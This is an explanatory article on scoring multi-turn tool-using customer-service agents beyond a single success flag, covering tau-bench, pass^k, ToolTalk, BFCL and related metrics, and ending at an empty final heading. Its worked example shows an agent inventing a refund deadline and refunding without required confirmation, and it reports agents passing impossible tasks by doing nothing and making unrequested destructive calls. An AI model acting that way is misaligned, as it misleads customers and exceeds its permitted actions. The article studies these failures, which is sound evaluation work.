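# Measuring multi-turn conversations between AI agents and users beyond task success

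## What a single success flag checks and what it leaves out

An AI agent for customer service is a large language model that talks with a customer and can also read or change a company's records. It does this through tool calls, which are requests to a program, such as to look up an order or cancel a flight. Each tool call has a function name and arguments. The company gives the agent a policy, a set of written rules that cover, for example, who can get a refund and what the agent must ask before paying it. A conversation usually takes several turns. A turn is one message from the customer (researchers say "the user") or from the agent, including any tool calls the agent makes before it answers. The trajectory is the full record of messages, tool calls and tool results, in order.

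Developers compare such agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For conversations with tools, most scoring rules produce a success flag, a single 1 or 0 for the whole trajectory. Leaderboards and model announcements report the average of these flags as a percentage. A flag is easy to compute and leaves little room for dispute, which explains much of its popularity. But an agent that asked before moving a customer's money and an agent that didn't ask can both get a 1, and a 0 can mean anything from omitting one number to cancelling the wrong flight.

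### A shop, an airline and a simulated customer

Much current practice goes back to τ-bench (tau, for tool-agent-user), launched in June 2024 by Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) describes two small simulated businesses, a shop and an airline. The shop has 500 customers, 50 products, 1,000 orders, 115 tasks and 15 tools, seven of which change data. The airline has 300 flights, 2,000 reservations, 50 tasks and 13 tools. Its policy is harder than the shop's, with special rules on baggage, payment methods and cancellations.

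In a test run, a second language model (gpt-4 in the original) simulates the user, playing a customer from a hidden instruction. The agent has the policy and the tools but not this instruction, so it has to ask what the customer wants. The simulated user sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls. The agent can take up to 30 actions, counting both messages and tool calls. When the simulated user ends the conversation, a program computes the score.

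The tools' code also enforces some of the policy's rules. For example, if the agent tries to charge a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. Other rules appear only in the policy text. The airline's free baggage allowance depends on membership tier and cabin, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. The agent can break rules like this without triggering an error.

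In the retail task used as an example throughout, the simulated user, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. All three items are in one delivered order, and the policy allows only one return or one exchange per delivered order. According to her instruction, if she can have only one of the two, she prefers whichever saves her more, but she wants to hear both amounts. The return would save her 54.04 and the exchange 41.64. The instruction also describes her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

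### Two checks and a product

The score of a conversation is

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}, \qquad r \in \{0,1\}.$$

The first factor, $r_{\text{action}}$, checks the final state of the database. For every task, Yao and colleagues recorded reference actions, which are the tool calls that make up a correct solution. $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 only if the database at the end of the conversation is identical to the one these calls would leave. Mei's task has one reference action, which returns the water bottle and refunds her credit card. The second factor, $r_{\text{output}}$, is 1 only if every required string appears somewhere in the agent's messages. For Mei's task, the strings are "54.04" and "41.64". The score is the product of the two factors, so it is 0 if either factor is 0.

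Nothing else affects the flag. The agent can look things up in any order and any number of times, and it can word its messages in any way. The check was designed to allow this variation because the same request can lead to very different but acceptable conversations, and comparing them with a fixed script would fail good agents for harmless differences. Human graders could handle the variation, but Yao and colleagues wanted a fast check that avoided subjective, noisy judgments.

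The final-state check is fast, but preparing tasks for it was slow. The check makes sense only if a task has one correct outcome, so the instruction has to settle every choice that could affect the database. If it doesn't say which card the customer prefers, the simulated user may name a different one on each run, and a correct agent will sometimes fail. The team therefore drafted an instruction, ran an agent on it, read the trajectory, tightened the wording and repeated the process. For the retail tasks, they ran a gpt-4-turbo agent more than 40 times per task and inspected every task it rarely or never completed.

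They wrote that a reward of 1 "might be a necessary but not sufficient condition" for a successful conversation. They gave the example of an agent that issues Mei's return without her explicit confirmation. The policy forbids this, but the database does not show it.

Passing the check is necessary for success only if the reference actions are right. In some tasks they were wrong, so an agent could do the right thing and get a 0. The announcement of Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, a later version of the benchmark, lists fixes to the airline, retail and telecom tasks for problems that include incorrect expected actions and ambiguous instructions. Many of the fixes came from an outside audit at Amazon.

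A second limitation is that a deployed service can't compute this flag, because live conversations come without reference actions. The usual substitute is an LLM judge, a language model that reads the trajectory and scores it against written criteria. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested whether the two are interchangeable by scoring 2,160 airline and retail conversations both ways. The judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's flag on only 56.2% of conversations, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. So the flag used in testing and the verdict used in production can measure quite different things, even when both are called "task success".

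### Repeated attempts

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Researchers who test code generation already used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. That measure suits a programmer who can test ten candidate programs and keep the one that works, but a customer gets only one attempt. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k independent attempts at the same task succeed.

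Suppose an agent tries a task n times and succeeds c times. The unbiased estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass\textasciicircum}k:\ \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k} \qquad\qquad \text{pass@}k:\ 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

and the benchmark's figure is the average over tasks. The symbol $\binom{n}{k}$ counts the ways to pick k attempts out of n, so the first formula is the share of such picks that contain only successes. The second is the share that contain at least one.

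Take n = 4 attempts, c = 3 successes and k = 2. Four attempts make six pairs. Three of those pairs consist of two successes, so pass^2 is 3/6 = 0.5. No pair consists of two failures, since there was only one failure, so pass@2 is 1. The same four conversations give 0.5 or 1 depending on which question one asks, and both measures start from the same 0.75 at k = 1. (Squaring 0.75 gives 0.5625, which looks like a shortcut to pass^2 but comes out too high on average when n is small.)

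In the original experiments the best agent, built on OpenAI's gpt-4o, succeeded on 61.2% of retail attempts, but its pass^8 was just under 25%. Yao and colleagues rightly presented this as a sign of unreliability, but it also shows that some tasks were much harder for the agent than others. If every task had been equally hard, the agent would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time (0.612^8 ≈ 0.02). A figure near 25% means that it solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never. Inconsistency on the same task and repeated failure on particular tasks are different problems for someone trying to improve an agent, and the curve of pass^k over k helps to tell them apart.

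The pass^k metric cannot detect a fault that the success flag misses. If an agent skips Mei's confirmation in all eight attempts but the database ends up correct each time, all eight count as successes and the task gets a perfect pass^8.

### What a zero leaves unexplained

To find out why attempts failed, Yao and colleagues took one gpt-4o attempt at each of the 115 retail tasks and read the 40 that failed. Newer models have replaced gpt-4o, so the proportions of each cause are out of date, but the exercise shows that the same failing score can cover different kinds of failure.

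A typo or an ambiguity in the instruction to the simulated user caused four of the 40 failures, and the team then fixed those instructions. The other 36 break down as follows.

In 20 conversations, the agent either made a suitable tool call with a wrong argument or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. One customer wanted a less bright lamp, preferably with an AC adapter, and the agent failed to pick out the one lamp in stock that fitted. In other cases, it left out a tracking number the customer had asked for or got a total wrong. Wrong information can also lead indirectly to a wrong database. For example, a customer who is told a wrong price may decide to cancel because of it, and the agent then carries out the cancellation as asked.

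In nine conversations, the agent made the wrong kind of decision, usually because it had missed a rule. Under the policy, the exchange tool works only once per order, and the agent must collect all the items first. One agent exchanged the first of two items immediately, so the customer could not exchange the second. In the last seven conversations, the agent finished only part of a compound request. For example, one customer wanted the address corrected on all her orders, and the agent stopped after checking one.

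The flag is 0 in all of these cases, even though they need different fixes: better lookups, closer reading of the policy, and better memory of what the customer asked at the start. The flag also doesn't measure partial progress, so an agent that completes three of four requests gets the same score as one that never finds the order.

A good retail score was also weak evidence that the agent was following the policy. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the agent's prompt, gpt-4o's retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, while its score on the airline tasks, where the rules are harder to guess, fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. They concluded that in retail the agent mostly relied on common sense and may not have been using the policy much. This doesn't prove that it was breaking the rules.

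### Full marks for an empty reply

Some τ-bench tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer asks to change a ticket that can't be changed under the policy, and the agent should refuse. The correct final database is then the same as the starting one, so an agent that does nothing also leaves the database in the correct state.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returns empty replies passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. The gpt-4o agent had scored about 35% on the airline tasks. A further 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks require only that some text from the database appear in the agent's messages, so an agent that pastes the entire database into the chat passes 40% of airline tasks and 9.6% of retail tasks in total.

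Zhu and colleagues treat this as a failure of task validity, their term for the requirement that a task be solvable if and only if the agent has the ability the test is meant to measure. Here that ability is to look up the reservation, read the rule, apply it and tell the customer no, and the empty reply does none of these.

An older leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, shows the size of the problem. The HAL team at Princeton kept it for the original airline tasks and has since stopped updating it. It has 26 entries, all with models from 2025, and the best reached 56%. Exactly half scored below 38%, the score an agent would get by never saying a word. Subtracting 38 points from every score wouldn't correct for this, because a working agent can fail those tasks by giving in to a customer and using its tools to make a change it should have refused. But a reader can't tell how much of a 50% score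 came from sound refusals and how much from passivity. To separate the two, the test would need positive evidence, such as a lookup of the ticket or a message that gives the reason for refusing.

### Five criteria, and a test with the user taken out

The successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer, like the agent, has tools. The agent can switch on roaming from the company's side, but only the customer can toggle airplane mode on the simulated phone, so the agent has to talk the customer through the repair. Success there often depends on the state of the phone, which the old database comparison did not cover. *τ²-Bench* expanded the possible checks to five kinds of criterion, and each task can use any subset of them.

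| Criterion | What it inspects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Database check | The final database against the reference outcome | The bottle's order has the status "return requested" |
| Status assertion | One condition in the final state of the world | The customer's phone has service |
| Communicated information | Required content in the agent's messages | "54.04" |
| Natural-language assertion | A plain-English statement about the conversation | The agent diagnosed the cause of the issue |
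| Action matching | Whether every reference action occurs in the trajectory | The agent made the call that enables roaming |

Unlike the other rows, the last two check the conversation itself and not only its result. An action-matching criterion would fail the silent agent on an impossible task if the reference actions included a lookup. In practice, the extra criteria have mostly gone unused. The telecom tasks use only status assertions. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) note in *A Matter of TASTE* that the action and communication checks do not count toward the main reward in most tasks, and they score their own tasks on the final state alone to match how others report results. They say this overlooks efficiency, intermediate progress and the quality of the interaction.

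The newest benchmark in the family, *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, September 2026), goes a little further in checking communication. It has a coding agent build a customer-service agent, then tests the resulting agent on simulated customers. A conversation still passes when the final database and the communicated information match the recorded outcome, but LLM judges with written rubrics now grade the messages. The result remains one pass or fail per conversation.

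Barres and colleagues also kept the success flag the same but varied the conditions of the task, to learn something about why an agent fails. In the default mode, the agent and the simulated user each have their own tools and must cooperate. In the no-user mode, the agent has all the tools, gets a written ticket with the problem and the success criteria, and talks to nobody, so communication can't be the reason if it fails. In the oracle-plan mode, the user is still there but the agent is given the correct sequence of tool calls, so it mainly has to guide the user through them.

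Pass^1 on the telecom tasks was 18 points lower in the default mode than in the no-user mode for gpt-4.1 and 25 points lower for o4-mini, two OpenAI models from spring 2025. The oracle plan raised both models' scores above the default, o4-mini's more than gpt-4.1's. So a large share of the failures appeared only when the agent had to work through another party. Some of the 18 and 25 points must come from two other differences, though. The ticket states the success criteria, which a customer wouldn't do, and removing the simulated user also removes its mistakes. The method also measures only the average loss from conversation, so it can't explain why any particular conversation failed.

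### Where the scores stand

When τ-bench came out, the best agent failed most airline tasks, so success rates had plenty of room to rise. Top scores now have much less room. In late November 2026, the top three entries on the *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, a leaderboard from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, scored 99.1%, 99.1% and 98.8%. The standard telecom set has 114 tasks, so 99.1% amounts to about one failure. Two of the three leaders, JT-35B-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, are light "Flash" models rather than flagships, which suggests that rank at the top no longer has much to do with overall ability.

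Scores on the airline tasks are somewhat less crowded. GPT-5.1 led OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* airline results with 80.0% on November 20, 2026. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model providers, picked the benchmark because even the lowest scores on it are high, so differences in score would point to trouble at a provider. It doesn't use the test to rank models by ability.

Newer domains leave more room for improvement. The banking domain of τ³-bench makes the agent search 698 internal documents for the rules and procedures it needs. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge* post, the best model at launch in March 2026 passed 25.5% of tasks on a first attempt and 9.3% in all four attempts, while frontier models routinely passed 80% on the older domains. By the start of December, the leaders on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* were at 51.3%, 50.7% and 50.5%, roughly double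 the best first-attempt score in March.

Keren and colleagues made the old airline, retail and telecom domains hard again by generating new tasks with more varied tool sequences, less cooperative users and misleading database entries. Gemini-3-Flash, which had scored between 0.82 and 0.94 on the existing tasks, scored between 0.28 and 0.61 on the new ones. The harder tasks restore the spread between agents, but a score of 1 still means the same thing because the final-state check is the same.

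In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the telecom domain of this family of tests with banking in its overall index, to get tasks that separate the leading models better. In September, it replaced banking with AutomationBench-AA, a set of business workflows with a different scoring rule. Each completed objective earns partial credit, but any guardrail violation reduces the score for the whole task to zero. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% under that rule, but it completed every objective without a violation in only 41.6% of workflows.

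For agents on the older domains, most of the remaining differences are therefore among conversations that already scored 1. A more precise success rate won't show whether those conversations were honest, within the rules and reasonably efficient.

### Mei Davis returns a water bottle

Take an invented conversation on Mei's task, with one change to the original: her hidden instruction also includes the order number.

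Mei gives her name, zip code and order number and asks to return the bottle and exchange the pet bed and the chair. The agent looks her up, reads the order and explains that she can have either one return or one exchange. She asks how much each would save her. The agent looks up the two products, rereads the order although nothing in it has changed, and correctly answers that the return would refund 54.04 and the exchange would save 41.64. It adds that the refund will be on her card within three days, but neither the policy nor any tool result contains such a deadline. Mei writes "then return the bottle". The agent immediately issues the return and tells her, and she ends the conversation.

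That makes six turns, three on each side, and six tool calls.

| Call | Turn | Function | Purpose | Changes data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | `find_user_id_by_name_zip` | Identify Mei | No |
| 2 | 2 | `get_order_details` | Read the order | No |
| 3 | 4 | `get_product_details` | Find the cheapest pet bed | No |
| 4 | 4 | `get_product_details` | Find the cheapest office chair | No |
| 5 | 4 | `get_order_details` | Read the same order again | No |
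| 6 | 6 | `return_delivered_order_items` | Return the bottle to her credit card | Yes |

Only call 6 changes data, and its arguments match those of the reference action, so the final database is correct and $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1. Both amounts appear in the agent's messages, so $r_{\text{output}}$ is also 1, and so is the success flag.

The repeated read is the agent's smallest fault. It took a moment, cost a little money and harmed nobody. The invented deadline is worse, because Mei is in debt and may well plan around money that is not coming by Thursday. The string check can't detect the false deadline because it only looks for required content.

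The policy also requires the agent to list the details of a return and get an explicit yes before processing it. The agent acted on Mei's "then return the bottle" before she had seen which card the refund would go to. Her request was arguably consent enough, and she would probably agree, but a mistake would have been hard to fix because a delivered order allows only one return or exchange. Researchers call a conversation like this a corrupt success, meaning that the flag is 1 even though the agent broke a rule or misinformed the user.

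The flag responds oddly to small changes in the conversation. If the agent had swapped the two amounts and told Mei that the exchange would save her 54.04 and the return 41.64, both strings would still appear in its messages. If she had then asked to return the bottle anyway, the flag would still be 1. But if the agent had invented nothing, listed the details and waited for her to confirm, but told her only about the 54.04, the flag would be 0.

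## Scoring whether the agent used its tools correctly

The final-state check on Mei's conversation depends on only one of the agent's six tool calls, the return. To judge the other five, an evaluator has to look at the calls themselves, usually by comparing them with a list that the test's author considers correct. The evaluator must decide which calls to compare, when two calls count as the same, whether their order matters, and whether to compare the calls or the states they leave behind. Published measures differ on these choices, so the same six calls can score anything from 0 to 1.

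Suppose the reference for Mei's task lists the return and the four lookups needed to handle the task correctly: identifying Mei, reading her order, finding the cheapest pet bed, and finding the cheapest chair. The agent made all five of these calls and read the order a second time.

### Which calls to compare

An unnecessary lookup usually does less harm than an unnecessary refund. Farn and Shin (2023) built the metrics in *ToolTalk* on this difference. Their benchmark has 78 conversations and 28 tools for email, calendars, alarms and the like. They label a tool as an action if it can change something in the outside world, for example by sending an email. They treat tools that only look things up more leniently.

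Let $G$ be the set of reference calls, $P$ the agent's calls, $M$ the agent's calls that match a reference call, $A$ the agent's actions and $I$ its incorrect actions. An action is incorrect if it matches nothing in the reference and ran without an error. Each reference call can match only once. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|M|}{|P|}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|M|}{|G|}\qquad \text{incorrect action rate}=\frac{|I|}{|A|}$$

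and a conversation is a success if recall is 1 and $I$ is empty. Precision plays no part in success, so superfluous lookups are free.

Mei's agent has a recall of 5/5 and a precision of 5/6. It took one action, the return, which was correct, so its incorrect action rate is 0/1 and the conversation is a success. An evaluator who compares only the calls that change data gets a precision of 1/1, which leaves out the repeated read.

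Farn and Shin tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These models are now outdated, but the results show why success rate, incorrect action rate and precision should be reported separately. On the 50 hard conversations, GPT-4 succeeded about twice as often as GPT-3.5 (50% against 26%), yet roughly a quarter of each model's actions were incorrect (25.1% for GPT-4, 23.9% for GPT-3.5). On the 28 easy conversations, GPT-3.5 succeeded 85.7% of the time with a precision of only 42.4%. More than half of its calls matched nothing in the reference, but this rarely made it fail the task.

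### When two calls match

The simplest rule counts two calls as a match only if the function name and every argument are identical. This is too strict for many arguments. An email to Ann and Bob is the same as an email to Bob and Ann, and two people may word the same calendar entry differently. Farn and Shin therefore wrote a comparison function for each action tool. These functions treat recipients as a set, ignore optional arguments that the reference leaves out, and accept free text if a language model's numerical representations of the two texts have a cosine similarity above 0.9. For lookups, they compare only the results, so two different searches that return the same record count as equal. However, two messages that differ only in the time of a meeting may well pass the text threshold.

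*AuditKIT* (2026), an open evaluation library, also offers looser settings. In its "subset" mode, the agent's call must include every reference argument but may include extra ones. In its "name" mode, only the function name must match. Looser rules make calls harder to pair. Suppose the reference contains a search for lamps and a search for black lamps, and the agent made both. Because extra arguments are allowed, a program that goes down the list may pair the agent's search for black lamps with the first entry, leaving no match for the second. *AuditKIT* avoids this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the most matches.

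Partial credit counts arguments instead of calls. The five reference calls for Mei have nine arguments, three of which (the order, the items and the payment method) belong to the return. Suppose Mei also had a gift card on file and the agent sent the refund there. Eight of the nine arguments are right, so partial credit gives 0.89. Under exact matching the whole return is wrong, so recall falls to 4/5, the incorrect action rate is 1/1 and the conversation fails. A developer can see from the 0.89 that the agent got only one argument wrong, but the score would be a poor basis for letting the agent handle refunds.

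A similar caution applies when the agent corrects a mistake. *M^3-Bench* (2025) pairs calls to the same tool by the similarity of their arguments, wherever they occur, so an agent that calls a tool wrongly and then correctly still gets credit for the correct call. That seems right for a lookup but less so for a refund, because the first call has already sent money to the wrong place.

### Whether order counts

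Precision and recall ignore order. Several measures bring it back in. One is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. *GRAFT* (2026) divides it by the length of the longer sequence and reports it next to an order-free score for tool choice. Mei's agent needs one deletion in six calls, so its distance is 1/6. *SkillGraph* (2026) looks only at the tools that appear in both sequences and uses, among other measures, Kendall's tau, which for sequences without ties is

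$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Five calls make ten pairs. If Mei's agent looks up the chair before the pet bed, one pair is reversed and tau is 0.8. If it returns the bottle before looking up either price, two pairs are reversed and tau is 0.6. The scores differ by only 0.2, even though the swapped lookups are harmless and the early return uses up the order's only return or exchange before Mei has heard the amounts.

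*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) takes the strictest position. Its benchmark, JourneyBench, represents a company's customer support procedures as a graph whose nodes are tasks and whose edges show which task may follow, depending on what the tools return. A loan application, for example, goes from an identity check through credit, financial and risk assessments to a decision. An agent that skips the risk assessment and approves the loan may give the customer what they wanted but still expose the lender to a loss or regulatory action.

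Each test conversation has an expected sequence of calls, $T_{exp}$. If the agent's sequence $T_{act}$ has any missing, extra or misordered call, the conversation scores 0. Otherwise it scores the share of correct arguments, where $C_i$ of the $E_i$ expected arguments of call $i$ are right:

$$s=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\sum_i C_i}{\sum_i E_i} & \text{if } T_{act}=T_{exp}\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

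The User Journey Coverage Score is the average of $s$ over all conversations. Mei's agent gets 0, because it read the order twice.

The study covers 703 conversations in e-commerce, lending and telecoms, with GPT-4o as the simulated user. Some conversations run normally, in some the user withholds information the agent needs, and in others a tool fails. The tools return prepared responses and there is no working database, so the benchmark can't score the agent by a database's final state. Balaji and colleagues compared two ways of building the agent. The static version gets the whole procedure in one prompt. The dynamic version gets one task at a time with only that task's tools, and a separate program picks the next task based on the tool results.

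| Model | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.564 | 0.717 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.437 | 0.649 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.253 | 0.578 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.252 | 0.330 |

All four models are old now, but the comparison between designs is still useful. A small model with the dynamic design beat a larger one without it. For GPT-4o, the designs tied on normal conversations (0.871 and 0.873), and the whole gain came from conversations with a failing tool, where the score rose from 0.511 to 0.857. Static agents tended to carry on after a failure, while the dynamic agent stopped. Part of the dynamic design's advantage is almost built in, since an agent that only has the current task's tools has few ways to call the wrong one. That is a good reason to build agents this way, but it makes the scores a weaker measure of how well the model itself understands a procedure.

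The score combines two kinds of failure, broken call sequences and wrong arguments, so 0.72 could mean that 72% of sequences were intact with perfect arguments or that 90% were intact with 80% of arguments right. The score also tends to be lower when the expected sequence is longer. An agent that gets each call right 95% of the time keeps a three-call sequence intact 86% of the time and a six-call sequence only 74%. This probably explains why the dynamic GPT-4o-mini agent scored higher with a failing tool (0.816) than when everything worked (0.718), because the expected sequence is shorter after a failure. Some conversations scored zero only because the simulated user made up details or ended the conversation early.

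### Milestones and minefields

Between ignoring order and fixing all of it lies a partial order, which says only that certain events must come before certain others. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, used this for a benchmark of phone-assistant tasks at Apple. A milestone is an event that has to happen. In one task the user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off, and the author defines four milestones:

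1. The settings show that cellular service is on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the right arguments, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent calls the tool that sends messages, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains a message to the right number with roughly the right text, after milestone 3.

Two of these milestones are calls and two are states, so the method can check both. Each milestone has a similarity function that gives every point in the conversation a value from 0 to 1. A program then tries every assignment of milestones to points that respects the required order, and keeps the one with the highest average similarity. That average is the score, $\text{score}_{M+}$. An agent that tries to send the message, gets an error, turns the service on and tries again can still reach the full score.

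A minefield is an event that must not happen. Lu and colleagues use minefields mainly for impossible tasks. In one, the agent needs the current time but has no tool for it, so any call to the tool that computes time differences must contain an invented value. The program scores minefields the same way as milestones, giving $\text{score}_{M-}$, and the final score is

$$\text{score}=\text{score}_{M+}\times\mathbb{1}[\text{score}_{M-}=0]$$

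where the last factor is 1 if the agent hit no minefield and 0 otherwise.

For Mei, the test author could require the agent to identify her first, then read the order, then look up the two products in either sequence, with the return appearing in the database last. An exchange on the same order would be a minefield. The agent scores 1. The repeated read doesn't lower the score because milestones don't measure efficiency, which Lu and colleagues report separately as the number of turns.

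Minefields share a weakness with τ-bench's impossible tasks: an agent can pass by doing nothing. In the 2024 results, Mistral-7B averaged 29.8 and GPT-4o 73.0, but on the tasks with insufficient information Mistral-7B scored 76.8 and GPT-4o 42.0. Mistral-7B often failed to call tools at all, so it rarely hit a minefield. Lu and colleagues describe such scores as a side effect of this.

### Comparing states and results after every turn

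*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) ranks models by how well they call functions. It scores single calls by comparing their parsed structure with a reference. The multi-turn part instead compares the states of the simulated services the agent uses. It has 800 conversations involving eight of these services, including a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. The user's messages are fixed in advance.

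Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, read the source code of the current release, 2026.3.23, to establish what it checks. After each user message the program runs the agent's calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another. Let $S_t$ and $S_t^{*}$ be the visible states of the two copies after turn $t$, $R_t^{*}$ the results of the reference calls in that turn, and $R_{\le t}$ all results the agent has obtained so far. The turn passes if

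$$S_t=S_t^{*}\quad\text{and}\quad R_t^{*}\subseteq R_{\le t}$$

and the conversation passes if every turn does. The state check covers calls that change data. The response check covers lookups, which leave no trace in the state: an agent that states a stock price without having looked it up fails. The agent also fails if it makes no call in a turn where the reference has one. The developers left a check on the order of calls in the code but disabled it.

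BFCL therefore doesn't penalize extra lookups, or extra changes that leave the visible state correct, such as deleting a file and creating it again. If an extra change leaves that state wrong, the agent fails the turn, and *Switchcraft* (2026) notes that BFCL gives no credit for repairing it in a later turn.

Kovalenko and Redchych measured what the checks miss. They replayed logged conversations and added two conditions for passing: no destructive call beyond those in the reference, and no duplicate write. A call counts as destructive if it deletes or overwrites data, moves money, reaches other people or acts in the physical world. The ranking of the 11 open models they tested hardly changed, but the gaps between their scores did. Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a small open model, fell from 70.1% to 53.6%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 64.9% to 59.1% and so overtook it. Many of the unrequested calls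 came in tasks where a needed function was missing and the model used a destructive one instead.

The same data show that low precision can be a weak sign of poor tool use. In 200 conversations whose references contain 1,142 calls, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 459 lookups beyond the reference. None repeated an earlier lookup in the same turn with nothing changed in between. Many were presumably the agent checking before it acted, which most people would want.

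BFCL also doesn't score turns where the agent should ask a question. In half of the conversations, one turn lacks a function or a piece of information, and the benchmark defines the correct response as asking for it or explaining what is missing. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, found that the scoring program skips this turn because its reference answer is empty. The developers added a check for these turns in 2024 but removed it eight days later.

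Each of these incomplete requests has a complete twin elsewhere in the benchmark, so Liu and Han could score the decision to act:

$$\tfrac12\big(\Pr[\text{acts}\mid\text{complete}]+\Pr[\text{holds back}\mid\text{incomplete}]\big)$$

Here "acts" means that the agent attempts a call that would change data, whether or not the call goes through. An agent that always acts scores 50%, as does one that never acts. On 223 such pairs, gpt-5.4 scored 80.7%, the best of seven models, but it ranked sixth by BFCL's own score on the same incomplete tasks. When Liu and Han told it to act and not ask questions, its BFCL scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, but the quality of its decisions did not detectably change. Tuning an agent on BFCL may therefore teach it not to ask questions.

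### Which score for which purpose

Applied to Mei's conversation, with the five-call reference, the measures give these verdicts:

| Measure | Mei's agent | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Final-state check | 1 | Whether the shop's records ended up right |
| Recall | 5/5 | Finding lookups or steps the agent leaves out |
| Precision | 5/6 | Cost, speed and unnecessary access to data |
| Incorrect action rate | 0/1 | Deciding whether the agent may change data |
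| Milestones and minefields | 1 | Tasks with a few fixed steps and some freedom |
| State and response checks per turn | Pass | Finding the turn where things went wrong |
| Strict sequence | 0 | Procedures that prescribe every step |

A score of 0 makes little sense for a shop that has no rule against rereading an order, but it might be right for a bank that has to justify every access to a customer's file. The strict sequence score is therefore best kept for cases where someone has prescribed the sequence and a deviation is a fault even if the outcome is good. For most shops, the final state and the incorrect action rate are a better combination, because they measure the result and the damage done on the way to it. None of the seven scores detects the missing confirmation or the invented deadline, because the agent still makes the right calls in both cases.

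### Several correct ways to do one task

Any comparison with a reference unfairly penalizes an agent that finds another correct way to do the task. In τ-bench's shop, the agent can identify a customer by email with one tool or by name and zip code with another. If Mei had given her email address, the agent's recall would have dropped to 4/5, and its strict score would have been 0 even without the repeated read. Mei's simple task already has four correct sequences, because there are two ways to identify her and two possible orders for the product lookups. In a task with five independent lookups, the lookups alone could be made in 120 different orders.

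Comparing final states solves this problem for τ-bench because all four sequences leave the same database. (Lu and colleagues mistakenly write that τ-bench requires one predetermined sequence of actions.) However, the check misses any action that leaves no trace in the final database. If Mei's agent had first opened the profile of another customer called Davis and read her address, the score would still be 1. It would also be 1 if the agent had changed Mei's address by mistake and changed it back a moment later. That does no harm in a simulated shop, but in a real one a parcel might have shipped in between.

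Comparing calls with the reference detects both cases. The agent fails Farn and Shin's success criterion because each address change is an action that matches nothing in the reference. Opening the stranger's profile lowers precision, but only as much as a harmless repeated read would. To tell these reads apart, an evaluator needs rules on which data the agent may open. *AuditKIT* has a similar metric that checks each call against a list of permitted and forbidden tools. The list would also have to cover arguments, since the agent needs the profile tool for Mei but must not use it on anyone else.

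State checks can also reject correct work. In BFCL, the agent fails if it completes an action one turn earlier than the reference does or writes a value in a different notation. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat et al., 2026), three experts reviewed 496 conversations and tasks from four families of benchmarks, including BFCL and τ²-Bench, and disagreed with the official verdict in 92 cases (18.5%). The causes included brittle state comparisons, wrong references and checks that accept only one route. Two of the four families use LLM judges, so the figure is not an error rate for state checks alone.

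One remedy is to list every accepted path. *AuditKIT* allows this and scores the agent against the path that fits best. According to its documentation, the result is optimistic because the program picks the path after seeing what the agent did. A list works for Mei's four sequences but is impractical for the 120 possible orders of five lookups. A partial order handles those better because leaving five lookups unordered takes no more work than leaving two, though an alternative tool still needs its own entry.

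Another remedy is to loosen the comparison of states. Vaghasiya and colleagues check that a set of conditions all hold after a turn, such as that the file exists and the booking has the right date, instead of requiring the states to be equal. Their evaluator agreed with expert judgments 95.5% of the time. Conditions allow differences that don't matter, such as the wording of a note, but they miss any damage that nobody wrote a condition for, which a check for full equality would have caught.

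*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) goes further and drops the reference. It checks only whether each call could run when the agent made it, meaning that the tool exists, the arguments fit, the preconditions hold and the values it refers to are available, so any workable order gets full credit. On a sample of BFCL tasks, a GPT-5.4 agent that followed an unchecked plan reached the right outcome 94% of the time, but only 47% of its trajectories were free of failed calls. When the plan was checked before execution, 94% of trajectories had no failed calls. The measure doesn't test whether a call was wanted, so a refund for the wrong item can still pass. It also penalises an agent that discovers the missing cellular service by trying to send the message, which Lu and colleagues deliberately allow.

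An LLM judge can also decide whether the agent used its tools correctly. For BFCL, *UniACE* (2026) prompts the judge to accept equivalent arguments and extra exploratory calls. Nobody has to list the alternatives this way, but the score is only as reliable as the judge.

### What the labels cost

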